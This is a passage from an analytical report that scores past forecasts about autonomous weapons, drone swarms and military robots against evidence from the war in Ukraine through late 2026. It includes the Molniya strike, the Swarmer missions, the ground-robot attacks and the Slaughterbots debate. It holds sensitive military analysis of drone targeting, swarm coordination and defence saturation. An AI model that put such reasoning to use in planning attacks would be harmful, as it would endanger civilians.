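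The account came from one side, and those parts alone could not confirm it, because they would also suit a drone that only navigates by camera and homes in on a target chosen earlier. If the specialist was right about the software, the V2U met the threshold of use in combat in 2025, and 30 to 50 launches a day for months would come close to routine use.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Better evidence came from a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone that came down at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. *The New York Times* reported the case in August, and The Insider retold it in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia module much like the V2U's. According to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), Russia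 had not encrypted the module, and its object-recognition code was still readable.

Investigators usually can't tell from wreckage whether a drone was picking its own targets, but in this case they could read part of the instructions. They also had wreckage from several other attacks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that they believed they could prove that Russia was letting AI choose the final target.

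People made part of the decision, because operators had first directed the drone towards a particular place. The software chose the petrol station if the operators had chosen only the district. If they had chosen the station itself, the software chose at most what to hit there, and a sceptic could call that elaborate terminal guidance. The drone seems to have missed its target. It hit a wall on its way to the station, and the debris killed the three people. Readable code shows what the software could look for, but not necessarily what it chose on that flight.

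Even so, this is the first case that meets the rule's standard for use in combat. The investigators were Ukrainian, but they had captured hardware and software, and they reached the same conclusion about several drones. The case doesn't show routine use at scale. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia is building a newer model, the Molniya-13, in large numbers, but nobody has published how many Molniyas of any model carry recognition software.

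Ukraine's own medium-range drones are harder to classify. One that permanently loses contact may have to select a target itself, but Ukraine has good reason not to say how often this happens, so this report does not count these drones as selecting their own targets.

### The raid on Kyiv

The attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 was much larger: РБК-Україна's *Росія випустила по Києву 29 реактивних дронів за п'ять годин* (2026) counted 29 jet-powered drones in five hours. Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, inferred from the scattered hits that the drones had chosen their own targets, but drones that lost their navigation and crashed would also leave scattered hits.

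Russia has been working on autonomous targeting. Molfar Intelligence Institute's study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), traces talks between a Russian drone maker and an AI team about guidance software back to 2023. The institute states as fact that Russian drones and missiles can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep going after losing contact, but it relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for what it says about weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

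Russia also would not have needed machines to choose the targets. *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (Shandra, 2026) reports that Russia's winter campaign is aimed at power, water and bridges. These targets don't move, so a planner can pick them from a map weeks ahead and leave only the navigation and final approach to software. The raid therefore shows autonomous guidance in combat, but not yet autonomous target selection. Wreckage as readable as the Molniya's could still provide evidence of it.

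Both governments expect machines to get a larger role. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelensky warned in late October 2026 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. His warning suggests that most drones were not yet choosing their own targets.

### Why recognition lagged

By 2015 software could sort photographs into categories fairly well, but ten years later armies still seldom trusted it to pick a target. One cause was poor image quality. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

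Suppose a drone's camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres the image covers a strip 1,000 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 1.6 metres and a 7-metre truck is four or five pixels long. At 100 metres the same truck is about 22 pixels long, which gives the software much more detail for recognising it. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers that distance in less than four seconds.

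CSIS gives more optimistic figures. It found that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. The two accounts probably describe different equipment, since a larger drone can carry a better camera. Manufacturers also supplied much of CSIS's information, and they had more reason to exaggerate than the manufacturer who complained about cameras.

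Soldiers also use decoys and camouflage. Ukraine puts out fake rocket launchers and radars that routinely fool Russian drone operators, and Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that machine vision was even easier to fool than the operators were. The published Lancet videos show hits on some guns and rocket launchers, but none shows the drone going after a camouflaged target. CSIS's Ukrainian interviewees said the opposite, that software could detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both can be true, because software that has learned last month's decoys may fail on this month's. CSIS notes that the models need constant updates from the front. The question was still open in October 2026, when LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) asked the specialist Maksym Savanevskyi whether dummy targets could mislead AI guidance.

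Computing power was scarce too. The Lancet is a small drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms, which leaves little room for a powerful computer with its own power supply and cooling. Ukrainian companies trained small models on small sets of images so that cheap chips could run them. By December 2026, some of Russia's autonomous systems ran on a hobbyist's single-board computer costing about $100, according to Kryzhanivska.

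A hundred dollars is still a fifth of the price of a $500 FPV drone, and the software or a better camera would cost extra. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directed the defence programme at CNAS, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that both armies would rather buy lots of simple drones and count on some getting through.

The war gave armies years of drone video, which removed one of the obstacles Boulanin and Verbruggen had described, a shortage of target images. Ukraine's defence ministry lets selected companies train their models on its footage inside a protected system. The added footage probably helps explain why convincing cases appeared in 2026 and not in 2022, though chips also became cheaper over those years. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had already cited neural networks and processing power as reasons weapons could recognise a growing range of targets, in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons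 Systems* (2022).

The danger of hitting one's own side depends as much on the surroundings as on the software. Suppose a program that recognises 90% of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of everything else is sent to three different places.

| Where the drone searches | Enemy vehicles | Other vehicles | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the front line | 5 | 15 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
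| On a supply road behind enemy lines | 18 | 2 | 16.2 | 0.2 | about 1% |
| In a city | 1 | 999 | 0.9 | 99.9 | about 99% |

The program is equally good in all three places. At the front line, where its own side's vehicles are mixed with the wrecks of both armies, one attack in four would go wrong, and few commanders would accept that. It would do very well on the supply road, but in the city nearly every attack would hit a civilian vehicle.

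We should therefore expect an army that mainly wants to protect its own soldiers to let machines choose targets far from the front first. If it doesn't much care about killing civilians, it can also do so over enemy cities, where mistakes won't hit its own troops. The strike on Zaporizhzhia fits this pattern, but the evidence may come from a city simply because Ukrainian investigators can collect wreckage in cities Ukraine holds, but not on a Russian supply road or in the middle of a battle.

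### The scores

*Losing Humanity* appeared in November 2012, so "20 to 30 years" means 2032 to 2042. The 30% rule allows an error of 6 years on the shorter horizon and 9 on the longer one, so the event counts as on time if it falls between November 2026 and November 2051. The Zaporizhzhia strike came a little over four months before that window, so the experts' forecast came true early. If the reports about the test near Chasiv Yar or the V2U are also true, it came true even earlier.

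The letter gave no year, but "years, not decades" most naturally means less than ten years. That gives a date of July 2025 and a window from July 2022 to July 2028, which includes all the serious candidates from 2024 to 2026. If the letter meant "a few years", which Mullins's dictionary counts as three, the window would have closed in the middle of 2019 and those candidates would all have come too late.

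Changing the definition has a bigger effect than changing the dates.

| What counts as an autonomous weapon | First one with good evidence | 2012 forecast | 2015 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that selects and attacks targets without further human action (the Directive) | Naval guns and the Harpy, in the 1980s | No score, because it was already true | No score, because it was already true |
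| A weapon that finds its target among ordinary vehicles, buildings or people (the reading used here) | The Molniya, July 2026 | 1, early | 1, on time |
| A system that pursues goals almost unsupervised in complex, unpredictable surroundings (CSIS) | None so far | Not yet due | Not yet due |

On the middle reading, the scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Threshold | Content score | Timing verdict | Reason |
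|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Human Rights Watch, 2012: fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years | Demonstrated | 1 | Early | Recovered software indicates that Russian drones were picking final targets by July 2026 |
| Open letter, 2015: deployment is feasible within years, not decades | Demonstrated | 1 | On time | Russia had deployed such a drone within eleven years |
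| Cummings, 2017: letting machines judge whether a specific target qualifies is several years away | Demonstrated | 0.75 | None | Right about the wait, but the software that arrived is cruder than the judgement she described |

The letter's score would stay the same if "deployment" meant use in combat, since the Molniya meets that definition too. A reader who thinks operators chose the petrol station could fairly reject the Molniya as evidence. The two older forecasts would then have no score yet, unless that reader accepted Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten quadcopters.

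Cummings loses a quarter of a point because she was writing about a more demanding kind of choice, in which the machine can confirm that it has found the right truck with the right people in it. Nothing recovered in Ukraine suggests that a drone can do that. "Several years" is too vague to score for timing. Boulanin and Verbruggen get no score because they described the technology of 2017 without predicting when it would improve. Their description would still have prepared a reader in 2022 well for the next three years of the war.

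## Swarms, ground robots and the armies' own targets

Armed forces also made forecasts about themselves, often with a number and a year. They should have been good at this, because an army decides what it buys, even though it can't control how quickly recognition software improves.

The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap got no score because a target isn't quite a forecast. But officers who set a target with a number and a year presumably thought they could reach it, and anyone can check whether they did.

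### Thirty per cent of what?

The best-known target is Russian. In January 2016, The Dragon's Tales' blog post *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016) reported that remotely controlled and robotic platforms would provide about 30% of Russian combat power by 2025, under a programme that the country's Military Industrial Committee had approved. A blog post is a weak source for such a specific figure. The date has better support: Al Defaiya's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016) quoted a robotics official named Popov giving the same year for the army's robot programme.

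Whether Russia reached 30% depends on how "combat power" is measured. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russian troops had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, along with over 4,000 armoured vehicles and other armoured weapons and 180 combat aircraft and helicopters. Drones made up 99.7% of those machines by number. At assumed prices of $500 per drone and $2 million per armoured vehicle, they made up about 9% by cost, and less if the aircraft are included. Combat power can also be measured by its effect. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, attributed up to 70% of the weapons and equipment lost in the war to drones, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026).

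Few people reading about robotic combat power in 2016 would have thought of small, disposable quadcopters. Russia was developing mostly purpose-built military vehicles, such as Marker, a robot that could guide five others. An unnamed source in DefenseMirror's *Russian Military to get Combat Robots by 2025* (2019) expected Marker to enter service by 2025. Chatham House found that Russia still had neither armed drones nor loitering munitions in active service at the time of the Nagorno-Karabakh war in 2020, about halfway through the plan. Russia probably passed 30% on the broader readings anyway, but with cheap drones, many of them from volunteers and start-ups, that had little to do with the original programme.

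### A general's guess about 2030

In November 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, the head of Britain's armed forces, suggested that an army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. He added "who knows?", according to The Independent's *Thousands of 'robot soldiers' could be fighting in British army*. He was describing a force for the 2030s and counted remotely controlled machines as robots. The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says* leaves "who knows?" out of the quotation, which makes his remark look more like a prediction than it was. A week earlier the head of the British Army had said he wanted teams of humans and machines to be commonplace by 2025.

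Carter's remark is too tentative to score, and the date it refers to hasn't arrived. But his number has become more plausible, since Ukraine was planning in April 2026 to field 25,000 ground robots (Military Times, *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers*, 2026).

### The US Army's 25-year plan

The US Army circulated a draft strategy for robots and autonomous systems, *RAS Strategy* (2016), in September 2016 and published the strategy in March 2017. The draft sorts the Army's aims into three periods. *The Army's Priorities for Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)*, a summary of the strategy by the conference organiser IDGA, has nearly the same list.

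| Period | Main aims | Nearest equivalent in Ukraine by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To 2020 | Small scouting robots, robots that carry soldiers' loads, supply trucks that follow a crewed one | Ground robots carry supplies every day, mostly under remote control |
| 2021–2030 | Swarms for reconnaissance, exoskeletons, convoys with no crew in the lead truck, first uncrewed combat vehicles | Small swarms and armed ground robots have fought |
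| 2031–2040 | Swarms that scout ahead of an attack, autonomous cargo aircraft, uncrewed combat vehicles that manoeuvre by themselves | Some cargo drones fly most of the way by themselves |

According to *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots* (Kimmons, 2017), the Army also imagined that by 2025 robots would carry soldiers' rucksacks on foot patrols while drones overhead warned the soldiers of nearby enemies. In another Army scenario, set in April 2025, uncrewed trucks followed a crewed one for 700 miles to supply an armoured brigade.

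The war in Ukraine shows that the Army judged well which parts would be hard, though it can't show whether American soldiers got these robots on time. Army planners called off-road navigation the greatest technological challenge for uncrewed combat vehicles, and expected the first ones to be remotely operated, semi-autonomous or able to carry a crew. Ukraine's armed ground robots are mostly remotely operated. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that writes software for groups of drones, put its system on ground vehicles around 2024. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that two years later the company was still looking for a way to make them navigate by themselves.

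The planners' date for autonomous cargo drones was probably too late. They put autonomous delivery by air in the 2030s, though they wanted to begin the programmes earlier. By November 2026 a Ukrainian assault battalion was sending out groups of cargo drones that flew computer-calculated routes without satellite navigation. An operator took manual control only in the last few minutes. The battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The ministry is promoting the technology, however, and gives no totals.

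### What a swarm has to do

The most ambitious of these aims was swarming, which think tanks had been promoting for several years. *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, CNAS, 2014) argued that cooperating robots could bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. It said that militaries that worked out how best to use them would have a "significant advantage".

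The argument drew on a history of warfare by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, which Scharre set out in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015). In this history, warfare begins with the melee, in which everyone fights alone. It moves on to massed ranks, in which soldiers support one another, and then to manoeuvre, in which separate formations do so over long distances. The next stage is swarming, in which many small, scattered groups act as one. Swarming is hard for people because every group needs a constant flow of information and commanders have to treat each one as expendable. Scharre thought it would suit cheap robots much better.

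Scharre also warned that "a deluge is not a swarm". A hundred drones can attack at once without coordinating, each flown by its own pilot or following a fixed route. In a swarm, the drones share their positions, so that they don't collide or all search the same field, and divide the targets among themselves. When one crashes, another takes over its job. The swarm must also keep working when some of the links between drones fail, so it can't rely on a single leader.

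A hypothetical example shows how much dividing the targets helps. Suppose ten interceptor drones face five attack drones, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of bringing down its target.

- If ten pilots each choose a target at random, they bring down 3.3 on average, because several may chase the same drone while another gets through.
- If they agree beforehand to send two interceptors after each attacker, the average rises to 3.75.
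- If the interceptors attack one at a time, and each goes for a drone that is still flying, it rises to 4.4.

Pilots in one room can manage the second method by talking. The third requires everyone to know immediately what has been hit. People can keep track of this with a handful of drones but not with hundreds.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, use a stricter definition, which requires the drones to agree continuously on a shared picture of the situation without a central controller. They wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no true swarming anywhere. Bates runs a start-up that sells the kind of software she considers missing, so she has a commercial interest in a definition that existing products don't meet.

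None of the definitions covers the large Russian raids that newspapers call swarms. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), most drones in those raids follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. Russia has since made some progress towards swarming. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russian long-range drones linked by mesh networks, in which each drone can relay its neighbours' signals. This helps the drones stay connected when a link breaks, but a mesh network doesn't by itself divide tasks among the drones.

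### Swarmer's missions

The best evidence of swarming in combat comes from a system made by the company Swarmer. A person chooses the target area and authorises the attack once the drones have identified a target. The drones then decide which of them attack and when, and if one fails, the others take over its task. According to The Decoder, the system typically flew three to eight drones at a time, and the company had tested it with 25. The system also cut the crew from nine people to three.

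Published mission counts differ widely. *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported over a hundred swarm missions. But in September 2025 Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, cited more than 70,000 operations in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, and in 2026 the company claimed over 100,000.

These figures probably count different things. The company describes the 100,000 missions, in text that Renaissance Capital reproduces, as flights by drones carrying its operating system "at varying degrees of autonomy". A flight by a single drone with the software installed would seem to count. If both 2025 figures are roughly right, about one mission in 700 used a swarm.

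Swarmer's revenue in 2025 was $309,920, nearly all of it from one customer, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026). That is enough to buy about 620 FPV drones at $500 each. Low revenue doesn't prove low use, since a young company may charge little for software it is testing in combat, but revenue this low would be surprising if swarms were in use all along the front.

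Kupriienko's claims about swarm size vary just as much. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), he suggested that one operator could control 20 or more drones, but that the numbers were lower in practice. The following spring he talked about swarms of up to 690. The numbers are lower in practice, he pointed out, because people have to carry, prepare and check every drone before it takes off.

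It's not entirely clear how much humans still decide. In 2025 Kupriienko insisted that the final decision to strike "remains with the person", although the software could cancel a task or change the target. In 2026 he described a hypothetical mission in which a commander sends ten drones to find and strike any tanks or jammers in a marked area. The commander would be responsible for making sure no civilians were there. Kupriienko compared this to firing rocket artillery into an area and denied that the drones would decide for themselves. Under the Pentagon's definition, though, they would be autonomous weapons, because no person would have selected the individual targets. Kupriienko acknowledged that an operator can't correct a whole swarm the way a pilot can correct one drone.

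Swarmer's software had been used in combat, but not routinely at scale. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that some analysts called this the first known routine combat use of swarming. It also reports that early missions overloaded their networks and that Israel had announced a swarm strike in 2021. Kupriienko conceded in spring 2026 that cooperating drones were not yet widespread.

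### Ground robots from Syria to Lyman

The best-known test of a ground robot in war before 2022 was Russia's trial in Syria of the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. In 2018 a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute reported that operators had repeatedly lost contact with it and could control it over only a few hundred metres among buildings, and that its cannon was unreliable. The Uran-9 was something like a small tank without a crew, and it was too expensive to lose whenever the link failed.

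Ukraine's ground robots have the same weakness. Samuel Bendett told Defense One that an enemy can jam a robot's radio or cut its cable, and that both armies often use a drone overhead to help guide the vehicle. But most of the Ukrainian robots do simpler work, such as carrying supplies, and losing one is much better than losing the soldiers who would otherwise have gone. One model that Ukraine approved in April 2026 carries 300 kilograms.

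Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that ground robots had carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026, including supply runs and evacuations of the wounded. That is about 290 a day along the whole front. The figure comes from the government and doesn't show how many robots reached their destinations, but even half as many missions would amount to routine use. Fedorov wanted robots to take over all front-line logistics.

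Armed robots came later. Bendett described small vehicles that carried mines into Russian fortifications ahead of the infantry, and others with machine guns that had helped take prisoners. In mid-2026 Davyd Aloian, a senior Ukrainian security official, said that Ukraine had begun developing joint attacks by air and ground robots more than a year earlier and was now "massively starting to implement this", according to a Defense One report reposted in Slashdot's *Thanks To Robots, Ukraine Is Now Talking About Winning, Not Just Surviving*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* reports that in September heavy drones carried attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines.

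The largest reported robot attack took place near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (November 2026) lists 28 robots. Eighteen carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were built to drive up to Russian positions and explode.

All of this comes from Russian Telegram channels, which also claimed that Russian troops had repelled the attack. The channels had little reason to advertise Ukrainian technology, and they called the attack worrying. But they had a reason to exaggerate the number of robots, because repelling 28 is more impressive than repelling ten. The attack probably happened, but the number needs confirmation from footage or from the Ukrainian side. Nothing in the reports suggests that the robots chose their own targets.

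### The scores

| Forecast | Threshold | Content score | Timing verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, reported in 2016: 30% of combat power will be remotely controlled or robotic by 2025 | Used routinely at scale | 0.5 | On time | Cheap drones passed 30% on some measures, but the planned combat robots did not arrive in large numbers |
| Carter, 2020: a British army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots | Used routinely at scale | None | Not yet due | A tentative remark about the 2030s |
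| US Army, 2016 draft: the first uncrewed combat vehicles, due in 2021–2030, will be remotely operated, semi-autonomous or able to carry a crew | Used in combat | 1 | On time | People steer most of Ukraine's armed ground robots |
| US Army, 2016 draft: swarms will widen reconnaissance at all levels in 2021–2030 | Used routinely at scale | None yet | Not yet due | Only small swarms have reached combat |
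| Scharre, 2014: militaries that learn to use swarms will have a significant advantage | Changed the course of fighting | None yet | None | No army has used swarms at scale |
| Scharre, 2015: steering each of a large number of robots remotely will take too many people, so they will have to cooperate autonomously | Used routinely at scale | 0.25 | None | Pilots are scarce, but both armies fly most small drones one pilot at a time |
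| CNAS, 2015: forces without the US military's institutional hurdles are more likely to embrace swarms | Used in combat | 0.75 | None | Ukraine fits well, but Israel's established military reported a swarm strike earlier |

The last forecast appears in CNAS (2015), a summary of an op-ed.

Russia's score is the least certain in the table. It is 1 if every drone counts as a combat robot, but if only purpose-built ones count, it is 0 so far and won't be final until 2028. The US Army's score of 1 was easy to get because remotely operated robots already existed in 2016.

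Scharre's 2015 forecast did less well because it overestimated how reluctant armies would be to use so many pilots. Ukraine and Russia both trained large numbers of them. The US Navy had already demonstrated a swarm of small boats on a river in 2014, so a forecast that swarming was possible would not have counted as foresight.

### Why the plans missed

The US Army's dates came largely from its budget. The near-term aims in its draft already had some funding, the mid-term ones were in budget requests, and the far-term ones had only a little research money. The planners said they divided the work into periods because buying equipment involves "many time-consuming tasks and processes". Such a schedule is a reasonable guide to when the American procurement system might deliver a robot, but a poor guide to how soon an army that urgently needed one could get it.

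Official plans also tended to start from vehicles that armies already had, and similar thinking produced the Uran-9. An Army briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, proposed a "robotic wingman". This would be an old troop carrier or Humvee driven by remote control until 2023, and then an existing combat vehicle with semi-autonomous driving until 2035.

In Ukraine the pressure came from a shortage of people. Alex Bornyakov, a deputy minister, told Euromaidan Press that the country didn't have Russia's human resources, and Kupriienko called the shortage of qualified pilots the key problem at the front. Kupriienko's company started with $70,000 of personal money and had 45 staff in late 2025. According to *Ukraine's soldiers cracked problem US chased for 30 years* (Mukhina, 2026), soldiers designed the system for dropping ground robots behind Russian lines, and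 it went from idea to combat in ten days. Units could order equipment directly from Ukrainian manufacturers through a digital system, which supplied more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare systems in under four months of 2026.

Around 2014 the US Army was also studying whether to cut its brigades from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 and make up the difference partly with robots, according to a US general cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Army considers replacing thousands of soldiers with robots*. But the Army was already planning to shrink from 540,000 people to 420,000 by 2019, and it could wait for better robots to be developed.

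No one could reasonably have expected planners in 2016 to assume a war like this one. The Ukrainian approach also wastes a lot of effort. Units began using AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but most had lost interest by June because a company had sold them cheap kits without training and the guidance didn't work.

The shortage of people is a better explanation for the supply robots than for the slow progress of swarms. A supply robot immediately spares the soldiers who would otherwise have carried ammunition to a trench. A swarm of 20 drones needs fewer pilots, but someone still has to carry all 20 to the launch site and prepare them, so it saves less labour than Scharre expected.

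## Mass killing, defences and spread

The armies planned to use swarms against enemy soldiers, but the short film *Slaughterbots* depicted massacres. Campaigners for a ban showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, an arms company's chief executive unveils a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies up to the person's forehead and sets off a small explosive charge. He says a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had the idea for the film, appears at the end to warn that the necessary technologies already exist.

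### Four assumptions

Paul Scharre replied within weeks in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that people could build such a drone, but thought the story around it depended on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
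- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 that they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons "can become scalable weapons of mass destruction". Russell had explained "scalable" to Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He said Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer. If software also makes the decision to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want".

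Scharre's second article, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), described the dispute as one about politics and institutions as much as engineering. Both sides agreed on roughly what a drone could do, but disagreed about who would build it and how others would respond.

The four assumptions are Scharre's interpretation of a work of fiction, so Russell and his allies may not have held all of them. When Crowder asked about the executive's boast that nothing could stop the drones, Russell replied that the executive would of course say that, but added that he himself knew of no effective countermeasures.

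### What governments built

Russia and Ukraine mass-produce small drones that kill people. The film's $25 million would buy 50,000 FPV drones at $500 each. Russia would use that many attack drones in less than six days at the daily rate Katola reported for early December 2026. No city has had half its people killed. Russian strikes with weapons of every kind killed 534 civilians across Ukraine in October 2026, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

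The main reason is that both armies use most of their drones against soldiers and vehicles, with a pilot flying each one. According to Choussat (2026), pilots are still needed because of problems such as decoys and the risk of hitting one's own troops. Those problems would hardly matter for a drone meant to massacre civilians. Russell told Crowder that 90% reliability would be enough for a slaughterbot, and that "even 50 percent would be fine". The slow progress of target recognition at the front is therefore weak evidence that the film's weapon is impossible.

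It is more telling that no government is known to have ordered the film's weapon. Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities for years and has a large drone industry, but has spent its money on bigger drones that can damage power stations and buildings. Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. Nobody seems to have run such a programme, so that guess gets no score.

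Russell also told Crowder that anyone using a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, but that an attack with tens of thousands would have to be autonomous. The war has tested this claim more directly. If each pilot can fly ten drones a day, 1,000 pilots can fly 10,000, and both armies have trained pilots on that scale. But those flights are spread over a whole day and a very long front. Flying all 10,000 by hand at once would take 10,000 pilots, so Russell's argument still holds for a single sudden attack.

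### Nets, guns and interceptor drones

The two men contradicted each other on defences. Scharre wrote that "every military technology has a countermeasure" and that the film's drones "could be defeated by something as simple as chicken wire". In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* in 2019, he listed jamming, microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones as defences. He also expected people to invest more in defences as the threat grew.

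Ukraine has since tried something quite close to chicken wire. Workers hang nets over and beside roads near the front, so that an FPV drone gets caught or explodes before it reaches a vehicle. In October 2026 the government made this protection a national standard in a strategy for defensive lines through 2028 (Mukhina, *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*, 2026). The defence ministry says more than 2,200 kilometres of road have been protected since April 2025, or about 115 kilometres a month (UNN, *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты*, 2026). Only a month earlier, Mukhina gave the figure as "more than 1,000", which was probably out of date or covered fewer roads.

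Neither figure measures how many drones the nets stop. The government has decided to keep paying for them, which suggests that they help, but they don't protect anyone who has to leave the covered route.

The results against long-range drones are easier to measure. Ukraine says it stopped about 83% of the more than 1,900 that Russia launched between 22 and 28 November 2026. It shot down 871 of the 1,126 jet-powered ones (77%) and stopped 91% of the rest. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) calculates that 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others got past the defences. Jet-powered drones made up just under 60% of the launches but nearly four-fifths of those that got through.

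These figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in making its defences look good. The 91% also includes decoys and drones that jamming brought down, and a drone that gets through doesn't necessarily hit anything.

The defences seem to have improved quickly. In late October, Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones*, described a mixture of fighter aircraft, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones, which are small drones that chase and destroy other drones. Fenbert reported that by 6 December the commander-in-chief was claiming an 80% interception rate for jet-powered drones in general. The October figure of nearly 60% covers only one model, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But if both rates were right for all jet-powered drones, the number getting through out of 1,126 would have halved in six weeks, from about 450 to 225.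 This fits Scharre's view that a growing threat attracts investment in defences.

This happened only after Russia introduced new drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces the same pattern through 2026, with Russia adding faster drones and Ukraine developing interceptors for them. Ukrainians were exposed while Ukraine developed each defence, and Scharre leaves this delay out of his argument.

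Russell raised a more practical objection when Crowder suggested fighting drones with drones. He said that the defenders would need them "prepositioned pretty much everywhere that someone might attack". Ukraine has had to do more or less that, with gun crews and interceptor teams spread across a large country, which few countries at peace would pay for.

Even a high interception rate also lets many drones through if enough of them attack. Suppose a town has three layers of defence, and each stops half of the drones that reach it. If 100 drones attack, about 12 get through. If 10,000 attack, 1,250 get through, and the town would need ten such layers to let only about ten through. Scharre was thinking of smaller attacks and Russell of larger ones, so both could be right about the same defences.

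The war in Ukraine is also an imperfect test of defences against the film's weapon. Jamming has stopped many piloted drones, but it would not stop one that needs no pilot. But a palm-sized drone with three grams of explosive couldn't get through a closed door. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls for the small ones, and Scharre proposed adding more layers in response.

### Armed groups and criminals

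In his third objection, Scharre thought governments could keep control of advanced military drones, but not that they could keep all drones away from terrorists. He wrote that the technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon was "already too ubiquitous to stop", and he thought a treaty would do nothing about these home-made weapons. Russell replied in the 2019 interview that inspectors could never find everyone making a few drones, but that a ban could prevent mass production.

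Scharre wrote his second article just after armed groups had attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones and an oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted more such attacks, "at larger scales, with greater autonomy for the drones", and eventually swarms. He doubted that such groups could attack on a large enough scale to justify calling the drones weapons of mass destruction.

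More attacks followed. In October 2023 Hamas dropped explosives from small drones on Israeli watchtowers at the start of its assault from Gaza. Mexican drug cartels have also used small drones to bomb rivals, soldiers and villages. In August 2025 a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia killed at least 12 officers.

The attacks also grew larger, though mainly those by one unusual group, the Houthis. US Central Command reported that American and allied forces had shot down 28 Houthi drones in a single morning in March 2024, about twice as many as in the attack on the Syrian base. But the Houthis govern much of Yemen and get weapons from Iran, so they are closer to a small state than to the terrorists in the film. They got their most capable drones because a government chose to supply them, not because governments failed to guard their stores.

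There is little sign of the greater autonomy. Some of the Houthis' drones fly to coordinates a person has entered, as similar drones did before 2018, and the cartels fly theirs by hand. Russell had expected small groups to do this. An armed group that can find a dozen pilots gains little from software that is expensive to test and might attack its own members.

### Kherson

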